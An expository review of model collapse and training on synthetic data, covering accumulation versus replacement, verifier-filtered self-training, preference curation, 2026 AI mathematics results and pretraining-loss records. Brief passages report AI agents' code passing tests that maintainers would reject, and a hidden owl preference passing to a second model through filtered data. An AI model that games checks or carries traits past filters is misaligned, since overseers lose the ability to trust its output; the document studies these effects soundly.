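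However, the failure to converge is mild in this model. Turgeman and Tirer show that the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice the first model's, even with no new human data after the start. If the first model were trained on a very large collection of human data, its error would be so small that doubling it would hardly matter.

### Why a synthetic majority slows recovery

With a fixed human share $r$, a chance error that enters at generation $s$ starts with a variance proportional to $1/s^2$. By generation $t$, the pull of the human data has reduced that variance by a factor of about $(s/t)^{2r}$. Adding up the contributions of all generations gives

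$$\text{squared error}\;\propto\;t^{-2r}\sum_{s=1}^{t}s^{\,2r-2}.$$

If people write more than half of each batch, the sum grows as $t^{2r-1}$ and the error falls as $1/t$, the same rate as with human data alone. If they write less than half, the sum levels off, so mistakes from the earliest generations dominate and the error falls only as $t^{-2r}$. At exactly half, the error falls as $(\ln t)/t$.

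With purely human data, halving the squared error takes twice as much data. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that it takes 32 times as much if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about $10^{15}$ times as much if 99% is. At 99%, convergence is therefore mathematically guaranteed but too slow to be of practical use.

Their simulations started with 20 human samples and added 10 samples per round for 100,000 rounds. When 90% of the added samples were synthetic, the final pool of a million samples contained about 100,000 human ones, but its mean was only about as accurate as the mean of 100 human samples. A perfect detector of synthetic samples would have made it possible to average only the human ones, increasing the effective sample size by a factor of about 1,000. When synthetic samples are a minority, the benefit of detection stays limited however large the pool gets.

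Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When each batch contained some real images, the quality score stayed better than the first model's, but it improved more slowly when the synthetic share was higher. With no new real images, the score never improved, but it did not worsen without limit. Contrary to the theory, improvement eventually stopped when the synthetic share was large. The researchers suggest that the simple model and training method may be the reason.

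### What a bell curve leaves out

A Gaussian is an unusually easy case because its mean and covariance determine the whole distribution, including how often extreme values occur. A model that gets those right also gets the tail right. Language can't be described by such a small set of parameters, so a model can estimate the frequency of common words perfectly and still contain no information about a rare disease.

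The theorem also assumes that the model could represent the truth exactly and that its output is a fair sample of what it has learned. As the closed loop showed, developers often favor likely outputs instead. Accumulation protects much less well against that bias. Take the earlier setting $\lambda=0.7$, which multiplies the variance of a model's output by 0.7, and leave chance errors aside. With a fixed human share $r$, the fitted variance settles at

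$$\frac{r}{1-0.7\,(1-r)}$$

of its true value. That is 77% if people write half of each batch, and 27% if they write a tenth. With no new human data, the variance goes to zero even though the original human batch stays in the pool forever. It halves in about 14 generations, compared with two under replacement.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not see such a decline in their text experiments. Even at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favors likely words, accumulation kept the loss steady or lowered it. This may be because they trained only a handful of generations, or because a language model can learn which contexts call for varied text, whereas a single bell curve has to average everything. But loss on a simple collection of stories is a poor measure of lost variety.

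The theorem also assumes that the human distribution does not change. If people's knowledge and language do change, old human data becomes a source of error too, and a pool made up mostly of old data will adapt slowly.

### Two pessimistic results

In 2025 Elvis Dohmatob and co-authors proved a result called strong model collapse. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Larger models can make the problem worse, at least until they are large enough to fit their training data exactly. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) repeat the warning about small shares of synthetic data but leave out these conditions.

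The result depends on the synthetic source never improving and keeping a constant share of the data. For example, when estimating an average, if a share $s$ of the samples comes from a source whose average is wrong by $b$, the estimate approaches a value that is wrong by $sb$, and more data in the same proportions will not correct it. In Turgeman and Tirer's setup, the synthetic source is the current model, which becomes more accurate as the pool does, so its error fades.

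The error that remains when a model stops improving can be small. If $s$ is 0.1% and the source is wrong by a full standard deviation, the estimate ends up wrong by a thousandth of a standard deviation. Ordinary chance error only gets that small after about a million samples. Strong model collapse is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to keep improving a model by adding data, but it does not mean that 0.1% synthetic text ruins a model.

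The other argument comes from the researcher Hector Zenil and concerns systems that improve themselves without outside help. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* presented it as proof that models need constant human data. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), each generation trains on a mixture of fresh outside data, with share $\alpha_t$, and the newest model's output. The mean then follows

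$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t+\alpha_t\,\mu+\xi_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean and $\xi_t$ is the error that each round of learning adds. The outside data pulls the model back towards the truth. As $\alpha_t$ approaches zero, this pull disappears and the mean wanders like the one in the closed loop.

If learning added no error, the share of outside data could shrink as $1/t$, because the shares would still sum to infinity and every old mistake would gradually disappear. But if every round adds an error of the same size, the argument requires a share that doesn't shrink to zero, since otherwise errors accumulate faster than the outside data corrects them. At a constant share of 10%, the variance of the mean settles at about 5 times the variance one round adds, and at 1% it settles at about 50 times. That level grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

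Zenil's conclusion therefore depends on discarding old data and on errors that do not shrink. Turgeman and Tirer keep the old data, so each new error affects a smaller part of the pool. This difference explains why Zenil can predict unlimited drift while Turgeman and Tirer predict a bounded error, even though both let human data dwindle to nothing. Zenil also argues that a verifier rarely rescues such a system outside formal domains, but that is a separate question about selecting output.

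### Which kinds of collapse does mixing prevent?

Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues saw collapse in the error curve from an experiment that kept the original photographs in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same curve, and each team was right by its own definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues' eight definitions make it possible to say more precisely what mixing achieves:

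| Definition of collapse | What the mixing results show |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Rare when data accumulates, though one small image study found fast deterioration |
| Any rise in error compared with human data alone | Still happens in the simple models and for generated faces |
| Error grows without limit | Accumulation prevents it in linear regression and the Gaussian model |
| Variety shrinks towards nothing | Preventable in the Gaussian model if sampling is fair |
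| More data helps less than it should | Happens with a synthetic majority, or a synthetic source that never improves |
| Whole categories vanish or blur together | Largely open, since a Gaussian has only one hump |
| The tail disappears | Open |
| The model produces things absent from human data | Open |

The best-supported results are about average error, which can hide changes on rare subjects. Suppose 1% of human text concerns rare subjects and a model's loss there doubles from 5 to 10, while its loss on everything else improves from 3.00 to 2.95. The average loss stays at 3.02, so a developer watching only the average would not see that the model had become far worse on rare subjects.

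Accumulation does protect the tail in one sense. Under replacement, a fact that one generation fails to reproduce is gone, but in a growing pool the original text remains. However, if models never write about the fact and every generation adds as much text as the first, its share of the pool after 100 generations is a hundredth of what it was. If the training set stays a fixed size, a text that people wrote once then has only a 1% chance of being in the next one. The missing glasses in the face experiment are therefore more worrying than the level loss curves are reassuring, because the model stopped drawing glasses even though the photographs with them never left the pool.

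Early losses of this kind may not show up in standard tests. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the spread of a model's predictions narrowed well before its ordinary validation scores worsened. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that losing the tail may harm marginalized groups most, because text about them or in their dialects is more likely to be rare.

### Many models training on one another

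So far each loop has contained a single line of models. In practice, a company may train its model on human text, its own earlier output and answers from a competitor's model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) describes such arrangements as a network. Each model or data source is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the second trains on data from the first.

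A source is stable if it receives no data from other sources, as with human data or a model that is no longer updated. A model that keeps learning is safe if it receives data from a stable source, directly or through other models, and if the same holds for every learning model upstream of it. Otherwise it collapses, meaning that its error becomes arbitrarily large compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of human data.

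This explains why distillation can work with no human data in the student's training set. If a teacher learns only from stable sources, a student that trains entirely on the teacher's answers is also safe from collapse. A model with plenty of human data can still collapse. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses even if people wrote most of its training data, because it picks up a fixed fraction of the other model's error, which grows without limit.

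Suppose 10% of a model's data comes from a closed loop whose squared error grows by one unit per generation. The model inherits a tenth of the loop's error, which is a hundredth of its squared error. It would therefore take 100 generations to inherit one unit of squared error, giving developers a long time to notice and stop using the loop's data.

In another example, one unchanging model supplies training data to four others, directly or through each other, and none collapses. If the first model starts training on output from one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of them also trains directly on human data. This happens because the first model is now part of a loop with no stable source feeding it.

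Wu and colleagues prove these rules for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broad class of statistical methods. They assume that every arrow carries at least a fixed share of the recipient's data, and that training sets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The second assumption excludes the accumulating pool described earlier. By their definition, a model trained on that pool would eventually collapse without new human data, because its error levels off while the error of a model trained on an equal amount of human data keeps falling.

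Training can be safe in this sense even when the sources are wrong or the models are alike. A retired model that confidently repeats a medical myth is a stable source, and models trained on it can learn the myth without their errors ever growing. Earlier work that Wu and colleagues build on suggests that when every model learns from every other, they can improve while becoming more alike.

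## When does training on a model's own output improve it?

In the loops described so far, each model trained on whatever its predecessor wrote. Developers who use synthetic data on purpose usually check it first. A model produces many candidate answers, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the answers that passed. If the new model produces better candidates, the developers can repeat the process.

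Training a model on its own output helps when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce, and the difference can be enormous. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes some problems chosen because nobody knew a solution but a program could check any proposed one. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 by 668 entries, each 1 or −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill in the grid, but checking one only requires comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

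Models can also produce correct answers without being able to identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five grids of numbers, a standard task in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the grids. When it generated 50 answers per grid, at least one was that close for 60.4% of them. But the answer the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the extra answers were no use without an outside check.

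### What a filter does to accuracy

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Then a share $pa$ of all answers are right and pass, and a share $(1-p)b$ are wrong and pass. The share of right answers in the next training set is therefore

$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts $a=90\%$ of right answers and $b=10\%$ of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, 36 right and 6 wrong pass, so 86% of the training set is right. The filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b=9$, from 2:3 to 6:1. If the next model is as accurate as its training set and the filter works equally well on it, another round raises the odds to 54:1, or 98%.

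Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters for accuracy. A verifier that rejects half of the right answers but accepts only 5% of the wrong ones does slightly better than the one above, though it needs more candidates. A verifier with $a=b$ doesn't improve accuracy, however strict it is.

An average can also hide a shift towards easy problems. If a model solves one problem in 90 of 100 attempts and a harder one in only 1 of 100, a perfect verifier keeps 90 solutions to the first and 1 to the second. Every answer in the training set is then correct, but only 1 of the 91 is for the hard problem. Developers can avoid this by keeping the same number of answers for each problem, as long as the model solves the hard one at least once.

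Feng and colleagues prove that a model can end up more accurate than the filtered data. In their theory, a model learns a simple rule for sorting items into two classes from labels that another model produced. No simple rule can fit both the right and the wrong labels, and with unlimited data the majority wins. The new model learns the best possible rule if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

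$$\frac{1}{1+b/a},$$

which is the point at which right and wrong labels are equally common after filtering. For the verifier above, the threshold is 90%, so even a generator that is wrong 85% of the time would be good enough. Above the threshold, the new model learns the exact opposite of the right rule.

Feng and colleagues tested this by training new models from scratch on the transformer's eigenvalues. Without a filter, a new model did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also tried imperfect filters, which accepted every right answer and some wrong ones. The new models began to beat the generator at a threshold of about 0.65, where the filter lets through a little over half of the wrong answers. The theory puts this threshold at the generator's error rate,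 about 0.8, so it predicted the direction of the effect better than the number.

In their other experiment, they trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on all the professional summaries, at least on that same measure.

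Llama-2 improved by training on the summaries that were most predictable to it. Using the stronger model Llama-3 to choose the summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Being better at a task evidently doesn't make a model better at judging another model's attempts.

### Where does the new information come from?

A theorem of information theory seems to rule out all such gains. Let $W$ be whatever the data are about, $X$ the data that people collected, and $Y$ anything that a model makes from $X$. The data processing inequality states that

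$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Copying, summarising or recombining $X$ can lose information about $W$ but never add any. On this argument, a model's output can contain nothing that its training data did not.

The theorem applies only if $X$ is the sole connection between $Y$ and $W$, and a verifier often provides another connection. In the experiment with news summaries, the best filter compared Llama-2's output with professional summaries, most of which Llama-2 had never seen, so choosing what to keep added human knowledge. A filter that keeps one answer in eight can add up to $\log_2 8=3$ bits of information per answer kept. Llama-2 also improved when it selected its own summaries, and Feng and colleagues attribute that gain to the new articles it had summarised, which were also an outside source.

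Information can also come directly from the world. Suppose a model proposes a thousand alloys and a laboratory makes and tests each one. The list of the ten strongest contains facts about metals that may not appear in any text, even though the model wrote every recipe.

Computation is the least obvious source, because nothing new comes in from outside. In standard information theory, anyone who knows the number 8,051 already has the information that it is 83 times 97, since the factors follow from the number. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed for perfect play. The theory doesn't account for how long it takes to work out the consequences.

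Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They consider all programs that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing time can find in the data. The remaining surprise is what looks random to such a learner. We can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The area is large when the loss falls a long way over a long time, which indicates that the model had a lot to learn.

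They demonstrated the idea with cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models learned everything almost immediately. With rule 30 they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. With rule 54 they kept improving as they trained, and the data's epiplexity was high. All three datasets came from random rows and an eight-bit rule, but only the rule 54 data contained much structure that the models could learn.

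This answers the objection that computation can never produce anything worth learning. It does not show that the result will be true or useful. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure helps with any particular task. A thousand horoscopes computed from a detailed system of astrology would also contain plenty of structure. Computation produces knowledge only if the starting assumptions are right and the steps are sound.

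Games meet both conditions. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. It trained on its own games, and the rules determined who won each one. It became worse at predicting professional players' moves than a network trained on human games, but it beat that network. It also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Anyone measuring only how closely it matched human play would have recorded a decline. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way, and Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as their main example of a program gaining knowledge without human data.

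### How refinement can turn into drift

The win-or-lose rule of Go has no blind spots, but most verifiers do. To see the effect, go back to the model that is right 40% of the time. Suppose that 5 of the 60 percentage points of wrong answers are of a kind that the verifier always accepts, such as a plausible formula that happens to be false. It still accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of the other wrong ones. If each new model reproduces its training set exactly, the answers change as follows:

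| Round | Right | Ordinary errors | Blind-spot error | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 46.5% |
| 1 | 77.4% | 11.8% | 10.8% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 1.4% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 0.2% | 14.6% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 92.6% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 0.0% | 50.7% | 95.1% |
| 40 | 10.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 98.9% |

This training greatly improves accuracy for two rounds, to a peak of about 85%. By then the ordinary errors are almost gone, and most of what remains is right answers, a tenth of which the filter rejects, and the blind-spot error, which it never rejects. Accuracy then falls, and after about 20 rounds the error is as common as the right answers. The share of answers that the verifier accepts still rises in every round, so a developer who relied on it would think the model was steadily improving.

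An error becomes more common relative to right answers whenever the verifier accepts it at a higher rate. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the blind-spot error would stop growing relative to them, and accuracy would settle at 89%. Occasional independent checks would also make the error less common relative to right answers if people removed more than a tenth of the blind-spot errors in each round and no right answers.

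Blind spots this large exist in practice. Programmers check code by running tests on it, and developers use the same tests to select a model's code for training. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, looked in *Notes* at code that AI agents had written to fix faults in real software. It reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. A model that learns from every passing change therefore learns partly from work the maintainers would reject.

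Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where a loop with a biased verifier ends up. They use linear regression, where a model is a list of numbers $\theta$. The verifier has its own idea of the right values, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what those values predict. For a suitable choice of synthetic data, they prove that after $k$ rounds

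$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2\;\le\;\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

The influence of the original data, which is in $\theta_0$, shrinks by the same factor every round, and the noise disappears if the amount of synthetic data keeps growing. The model therefore converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same estimate.

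For example, suppose the true value is 0, the model's first estimate is 2, the verifier's estimate is −0.5, and each round of training halves the distance between the model and the verifier. The model's estimates are then 2, 0.75, 0.13, −0.19 and −0.34. Its error is smallest after the second round, then grows and approaches the verifier's error of 0.5. After four rounds the model is still much more accurate than it was at the start, so whether such a loop is worth running depends on how the verifier's error compares with the model's.

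Verification also does more than the larger samples discussed earlier, which only slow the drift, because a filter pulls the model back towards the verifier's judgement in every round. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to provide this pull, using samples labelled as good or bad. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, they report that it prevented collapse in simple statistical models without requiring ever-larger samples.

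Yi and colleagues then tried the loop on images. They trained a generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits, and in each round they kept, for each digit, the 10% of its output that a second network rated most realistic. After 40 rounds the generator's score had improved to 21.17 (lower is better), while a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures scored 17.56. Without the filter, the images got much worse.

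But the best filter had been trained on all 60,000 real pictures, so the generator was learning about them indirectly. With filters trained on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse. Yi and colleagues also found that the filter tended to reject the kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly. When they repeated the experiment with news summaries over 15 rounds, again selecting by similarity to human summaries, the scores rose and then levelled off.

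Some traits can pass through a content filter even if nothing in the accepted text expresses them. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and then had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model acquired the preference from training on this data, even when the researchers filtered it first. This happened only when both models had started as copies of the same model. That is often the case when developers train a model on its own output, so they cannot assume that a training set is harmless just because every item in it is correct.

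### When preference is the filter

People often filter pictures, stories and advice by what they like. The image generator Midjourney offers four versions of each picture, and users choose one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when models train repeatedly on outputs chosen this way.

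They give each output $x$ a score $r(x)$ for how much people like it, and assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If people choose among very many options, the distribution changes in each round to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

Outputs with an above-average value of $e^{r}$ become more common, and the effect compounds with each round. Suppose a model draws in two styles equally often, and people prefer one of them 60% of the time in a direct comparison. That style makes up 60% of the output after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. The other style almost disappears, although nobody wanted that and four people in ten preferred it. With only four options to choose from, the change is slower but goes in the same direction.

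Ferbach and colleagues show that retraining a model for $t$ rounds on the outputs people select has the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings. As $t$ grows, the equivalent feedback training lets the model move further from its starting point. People who post only the pictures they like are therefore training future models on their taste, whether or not developers intend it.

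The average score rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary, and stops rising when all outputs score equally well. The diversity that remains depends on how many different outputs share the top score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that those outputs survive in their original proportions, while all others disappear. Only a few outputs may share the top score if people judge by taste. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, all right answers share it, so in this theory a perfect proof checker preserves the variety among correct proofs. The chance losses described earlier would still reduce that variety, and a developer who also rewards short or elegant proofs makes the score depend partly on taste again.

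In an experiment with small photographs in ten categories, Ferbach and colleagues used an image classifier in place of people. When the classifier favoured pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the model ended up producing mostly aeroplanes. They then had the classifier favour any picture it could classify confidently, whatever the category. The ten categories still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A preference that seems unrelated to diversity can therefore reduce it.

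Real data helped here too: when the researchers mixed two parts real photographs with one part selected output, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data, but it holds only if the share of selected output is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options people choose from. Midjourney offers four options, so the share would have to be below a quarter.

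The outcome also depends on whose preferences count. Ferbach and colleagues note that a small, mostly Western group rated the pictures in one widely used collection. The mathematics also assumes that tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets people's preferences change along with the models' output. It identifies preference drift as a risk alongside lost diversity, and again finds that real data has a stabilising effect. If tastes follow the models, asking people whether the output has improved is no longer an independent test.

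### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics is close to the ideal case for verification. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. Near-perfect checking matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100, and the verifier accepts every right solution. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only 9% of the accepted solutions are right. If it accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones, 91% are right.

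On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price a developer can afford to fail nine times out of ten, as long as it has a reliable way to identify the successes.

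Even with Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians originally posed, as Leech and colleagues point out. Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so it would accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

The solutions also combine human material with new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". The ingredients came from people, but no one had seen that they would solve these problems. The solutions are therefore insights in the sense used here, and a good example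 of computation turning an implicit consequence into usable knowledge. In *The Mathocalypse*, a computer scientist's account of the release, Aaronson (2026) also credited the papers with "clever new ideas", but knew of no direct practical use for them yet.

OpenAI's release was part of a larger trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's internal models. A few years earlier, people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

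A computer can search for counterexamples by trying many cases, but Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

Counts of newly solved problems can be too high. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier. An earlier solution is much less likely to go unnoticed for a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

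The results do not show how much training on their own checked output improved the models. But they do show that a model trained largely on human text can produce work that people have not already written. Each checked proof can now go into the training data of later models, which would move them further from the distribution of human text and make them better at mathematics.

Proof checkers cannot determine which theorems are worth proving. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance. Most other work depends much more on such judgement.

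Progress in mathematics may therefore not carry over to other work at the same speed. On checkable tasks, developers can run the loop many times before the verifier's errors become a problem. For essays or advice, they mostly have to rely on preferences or another model's ratings, with the effects that Ferbach et al. and Yi et al. describe. The experiments offer only limited evidence against Zenil's view that a verifier rarely rescues self-training outside formal domains. Filtering improved news summaries, but the best filters compared them with summaries that people had already written.

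Some open-ended work has an independent test, but the test is slow because people and organisations have to carry it out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effect on society more than progress in capabilities does. A town running such a test on a new road layout has to build the junctions and then count crashes for several years to find out whether the layout reduces accidents. By then, developers may have trained many generations of models on the layouts reviewers liked best.

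## What evidence would tell drift from refinement?

Developers have to choose training data for their next model long before slow tests such as crash counts finish, so they need quicker evidence. Several measurements can help, though none is enough alone.

### Loss on human text

If researchers test every model on the same human text, the text's own unpredictability stays constant, so any change in expected loss comes from how closely the model matches the people who wrote it. Models that drift away from people should therefore get worse at predicting human text, starting with the tail.

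Higher loss doesn't prove drift, however, since a model that has stopped making people's mistakes will also predict them less well. The comparison is cleanest for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

The best public record of this kind comes from OpenAI, which published it in November 2026 with Pachocki's essay. It covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

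A fall of 0.022 means the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rises by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by about 17%. At these rates, the models improved more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

At face value, this is the opposite of drift. The models moved closer to the source of the held-out code while developers were using more and more synthetic data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a similar curve for Anthropic's models, with loss also falling over time.

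The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for the long, nearly flat stretch before 2026 than synthetic data holding the models back. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced gains all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models.

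Loss on a base model can't measure that kind of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that earn a reward. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A record of pretraining loss therefore leaves out the stage at which models learn most directly from their own output.

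### What could distort the loss record

One possible distortion comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total surprise at a file is 600. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.60 per token. If a new tokenizer splits it into only 950, the loss is 0.63, though the model predicts the file equally well. That difference is more than a year's progress at the old rate. If GPT-4o's tokenizer does produce longer tokens, the early progress was faster than it looks and the change in 2026 was less abrupt. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters, not tokens, would solve the problem.

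The mixture of training data also matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it gets no better at predicting letters, novels or court records. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out set is small. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

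To judge drift, we most need to know who wrote the held-out code and when. METR describes it as code from OpenAI's codebase, which doesn't establish either. The software company Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI kept its main code repository out of GPT-4.5's training to use it as a test, but the 2026 held-out set may be different. Programmers have used AI code suggestions since 2021, so even fairly old files may contain some model output.

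Suppose models wrote a fifth of the set. A new model trained on similar output might cut its loss on that fifth from 0.6 to 0.3 without improving on the human part. The average would then fall by 0.06, which is almost three years' progress at the old rate. Software companies usually record when each line of code was added, so OpenAI could remove most of this doubt by reporting the loss separately for lines written before 2021.

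A private test set avoids the problem of test answers leaking into training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) concluded that a popular public programming test had leaked this way, which lets a model score well by reproducing memorized answers. Old human text on the web has the same weakness. Recent text is less likely to have leaked but more likely to include machine writing, which detectors can't reliably remove. Unpublished human writing from before 2021 would avoid both problems.

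### Why the tail needs its own figure

An average can easily hide damage to the tail. Suppose a rare term accounts for one token in 10,000, and a model's probability for it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The average loss rises by only about 0.0005. At the 2026 rate of progress, about a day's improvement on everything else would offset that.

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models predict text from 546 separate domains, rather than from one pooled collection. A test for drift could go further and group passages by how rare their words, facts or dialects were in human writing before 2022, then measure how well each new generation of models predicts each group.

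Researchers should choose the rare passages without using any of the models under test. If they pick the passages that the old model predicts worst, some will be included only because that model happened to do badly on them, and almost any new model will look better.

Falling loss in every group of old human text, including rare groups, would be strong evidence against drift in pretraining. OpenAI's record provides this kind of evidence only for average loss on one company's code.

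### One attempt against many

A model can get better at solving problems while losing some of the ways it used to solve them. To detect this, researchers compare its success in one attempt, called pass@1, with its success in many. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k(x)=1-(1-p_x)^k.$$

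Averaging over all problems gives the model's pass@k.

Much of this research concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides which answers earn a reward. This training reliably raises pass@1, the rate at which a model solves problems on a single attempt. But when researchers allow many attempts, the base model often overtakes the trained one. Yue and colleagues reported this reversal in 2025. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), it has become evidence for the view that such training only sharpens abilities the base model already had.

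To see how the reversal happens, suppose that algebra always solves 80 out of 100 problems and never solves the other 20, which only a diagram can solve. At first, the model uses each method half the time. Because algebra earns more rewards, training raises its share to 90% of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
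| 2 | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 93.0% |

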